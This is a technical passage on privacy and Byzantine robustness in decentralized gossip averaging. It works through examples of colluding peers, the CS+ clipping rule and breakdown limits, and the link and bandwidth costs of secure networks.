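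In one example round, A, B and C have the lines $5+3x$, $8+10x$ and $3+20x$, in ordinary arithmetic. A and B use the point 1, A and C use 2, and B and C use 3. Each pair moves to the midpoint of its two values.

| | Values at 1, 2 and 3 | Values after the exchange | New constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 11, 14 | 13, 27, 14 | 17 |
| B | 18, 28, 38 | 13, 28, 50.5 | −7 |
| C | 23, 43, 63 | 23, 27, 50.5 | 6 |

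The new numbers are very different from the old ones, but they still add up to 16. If every peer uses the same degree $p$, all three numbers approach the exact average, about 5.33, over many rounds. If peers choose different degrees, they still agree on a number, but it may not be the average.

The privacy guarantee covers only the messages of a single round. If the peers move their values in small steps, A's line hardly changes between rounds, so a neighbour that receives 8 at point 1 and then about 11 at point 2 can estimate A's 5 without an accomplice. Zhang and colleagues describe a peer's number as totally confidential if $p$ is at least the number of its neighbours. That can't hold for a whole run that ends with the exact average, because if all of a peer's neighbours collude, the peer is a group of one and its subtotal is its own number.

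The four conditions compare as follows:

| Source | Condition | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Honest peers form one connected group | Colluding peers who can also read all unencrypted messages |
| Gupta and colleagues | The network stays connected without any $t$ peers | Up to $t$ colluding peers, but no eavesdropper |
| Chen and colleagues | One neighbour outside the collusion, or one unread link | Colluding peers or an eavesdropper, but not both together |
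| Zhang and colleagues | Attackers obtain at most $p$ of a peer's shares in a round | Colluding neighbours and eavesdroppers, within one round |

### Byzantine peers in sparse networks

Resisting Byzantine peers takes more than a connected group of honest ones. The honest peers also need enough links among themselves to outweigh false values. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, express the limit with two numbers: the algebraic connectivity $\mu$ of the honest peers' network, and the largest number $b$ of Byzantine neighbours that any honest peer has. They call a method robust if it brings the honest peers' values closer, on average, to their true mean. If

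$$\mu \le 2b,$$

no method can guarantee this from $\mu$ and $b$ alone, because it fails on at least one network with those values.

For example, six peers can form two triangles, A-C-E and B-D-F, with further links between A and B, C and D, and E and F. Any two peers can leave without disconnecting the others, so the network meets the privacy condition for two colluding peers.

Now suppose E and F are Byzantine. Each honest peer has one Byzantine neighbour, so $b=1$. The honest peers form a ring of four with $\mu=2$, exactly at the limit. A and B hold 0, and C and D hold 10, so the honest mean is 5. E and F both report their value as −10 to A and B, and as 20 to C and D.

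A and B now see one pair of neighbours at 10 and another at −10. If C and D are honest, the mean is 5, but if E and F are honest, it is −5. Moving towards one possible mean takes A and B farther from the other, so they can do no better than stay at 0. C and D face the same problem, with one pair of neighbours at 0 and another at 20. Two corrupt peers who only listen would learn just the honest peers' total, but by sending false values they can stop the honest peers from making any progress.

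The detector in Palanciyan's thesis assumes that fewer than half of each peer's neighbours are Byzantine and that the network stays connected without the Byzantine peers. Both assumptions hold here, so they aren't enough when honest peers' values differ this much.

For the same set of corrupt peers, the robustness condition is always stricter than the privacy condition. If the honest peers split into separate groups, $\mu$ is zero, so any network with $\mu > 2b$ also keeps them in one group. In a fully connected network of 100 peers, two honest peers can hide their individual numbers from 98 colluders, but robustness is possible against at most 33 Byzantine peers.

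The 2024 paper reports that its clipping method, CG+, nearly reaches the limit. A revised version presented at a conference in 2025, *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, makes a weaker claim. Its practical rule, CS+, needs $\mu > 4b$, which allows 19 Byzantine peers out of 100 in a fully connected network. This is still an improvement on an earlier guarantee, which covered only one Byzantine peer in a fully connected network with 100 honest ones. A version of the rule that reaches the limit would have to know which peers are Byzantine, and whether a practical rule can reach the limit remains an open question.

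CS+ chooses its clipping limit from the messages a peer receives. Suppose a peer holds 4, its neighbours send 2, 5, 6 and 1000, and $b=1$. The differences from its own value are −2, 1, 2 and 996. CS+ limits the size of each difference to the $2b$-th largest size, here 2, which leaves −2, 1, 2 and 2. The peer then adds a fraction of their sum to its value. If the fraction is one fifth, the value changes from 4 to 4.6.

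Repeating this brings the honest peers' values together, but each repetition can pull their mean away from the true one. In a poorly connected network, the peers may agree on a value farther from the true mean than their original values were.

Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack for sparse networks. It finds the two groups of honest peers that are most weakly connected to each other and pushes them in opposite directions. In a test on MNIST, it damaged three other robust methods more than two existing attacks did, while CS+ held up well.

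A network that meets both conditions doesn't automatically provide both privacy and robustness. CS+ compares a peer's model with each neighbour's model, so it can't run directly on masked messages.

### The cost of adding links

Each peer needs at least $t+1$ neighbours to withstand $t$ colluders, because otherwise all its neighbours could be colluders. A network of $n$ peers therefore needs at least $n(t+1)/2$ links.

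Robustness requires about three times as many neighbours as privacy does. If any $f$ peers could be Byzantine, an honest peer with fewer than $3f$ neighbours might have $f$ Byzantine ones and fewer than $2f$ honest ones. The network would then fail the condition $\mu > 2f$, because $\mu$ can barely exceed the smallest number of honest neighbours that any honest peer has.

The table shows how many links, and therefore how many pairwise secrets, each goal requires. The second and third rows give minimums, and a badly arranged network needs more links.

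| | 10 peers | 100 peers | 1,000 peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, private against one curious peer | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Private against 10% of peers colluding | 10 | 550 | 50,500 |
| Robust against 10% of peers being Byzantine | 15 | 1,500 | 150,000 |
| Every peer linked to every other | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 |

Keys account for the smaller part of the overhead of secure links. A peer can use one long-term key to authenticate all its links, so a network of 1,000 peers needs only 1,000 certified public keys. Even with ML-KEM, agreeing on a secret takes about 2.3 kilobytes per link, or 2.3 megabytes for a peer with 999 neighbours.

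The more neighbours a peer has, the more data it sends in updates. For a model with a million four-byte parameters, a peer sends 8 megabytes per round in a ring, 404 megabytes with 101 neighbours and 4 gigabytes in a fully connected network. However, sparse networks need more rounds to reach agreement, which offsets some of the reduction in traffic.

### When peers leave or links change

A network that withstands $t$ colluders is guaranteed to withstand only $t-q$ after $q$ peers leave. For example, a ring becomes a chain when one peer leaves, and any curious peer between the ends can then split it. Designers should therefore plan for expected departures as well as colluders.

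Changes in membership can also expose numbers that were hidden in a group total. In the chain of five, C knew only that A and B held 13 together. If A leaves and B's number stays the same, C learns B's 8 from the next exact sum and can subtract it from 13 to get A's 5. In training, updates change from round to round, so subtraction gives only an estimate.

When a peer drops out mid-round, masks or noise also remain uncancelled. *Distributed Privacy Preserving Iterative Summation Protocols* (2020) proposes ways to compute a sum even as peers join and leave. With neighbour-level Shamir sharing, any $p+1$ neighbours can rebuild a lost peer's number, but they could also do so while the peer is still online.

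Robustness guarantees can disappear too. With 19 Byzantine peers among 100, CS+ needs more than 76 honest peers in a fully connected network. There are 81, so the guarantee ends if five of them leave. An attacker that can block links can cause this without corrupting any more peers.

Honest peers can also weaken the network by mistake. In Palanciyan's detection method, a peer that flags a neighbour ignores that neighbour's updates and sends it none until a later check clears it. Every false alarm therefore removes a link between honest peers. Privacy noise and masks cause more false alarms, so they can break up the connected group that keeps individual updates hidden.
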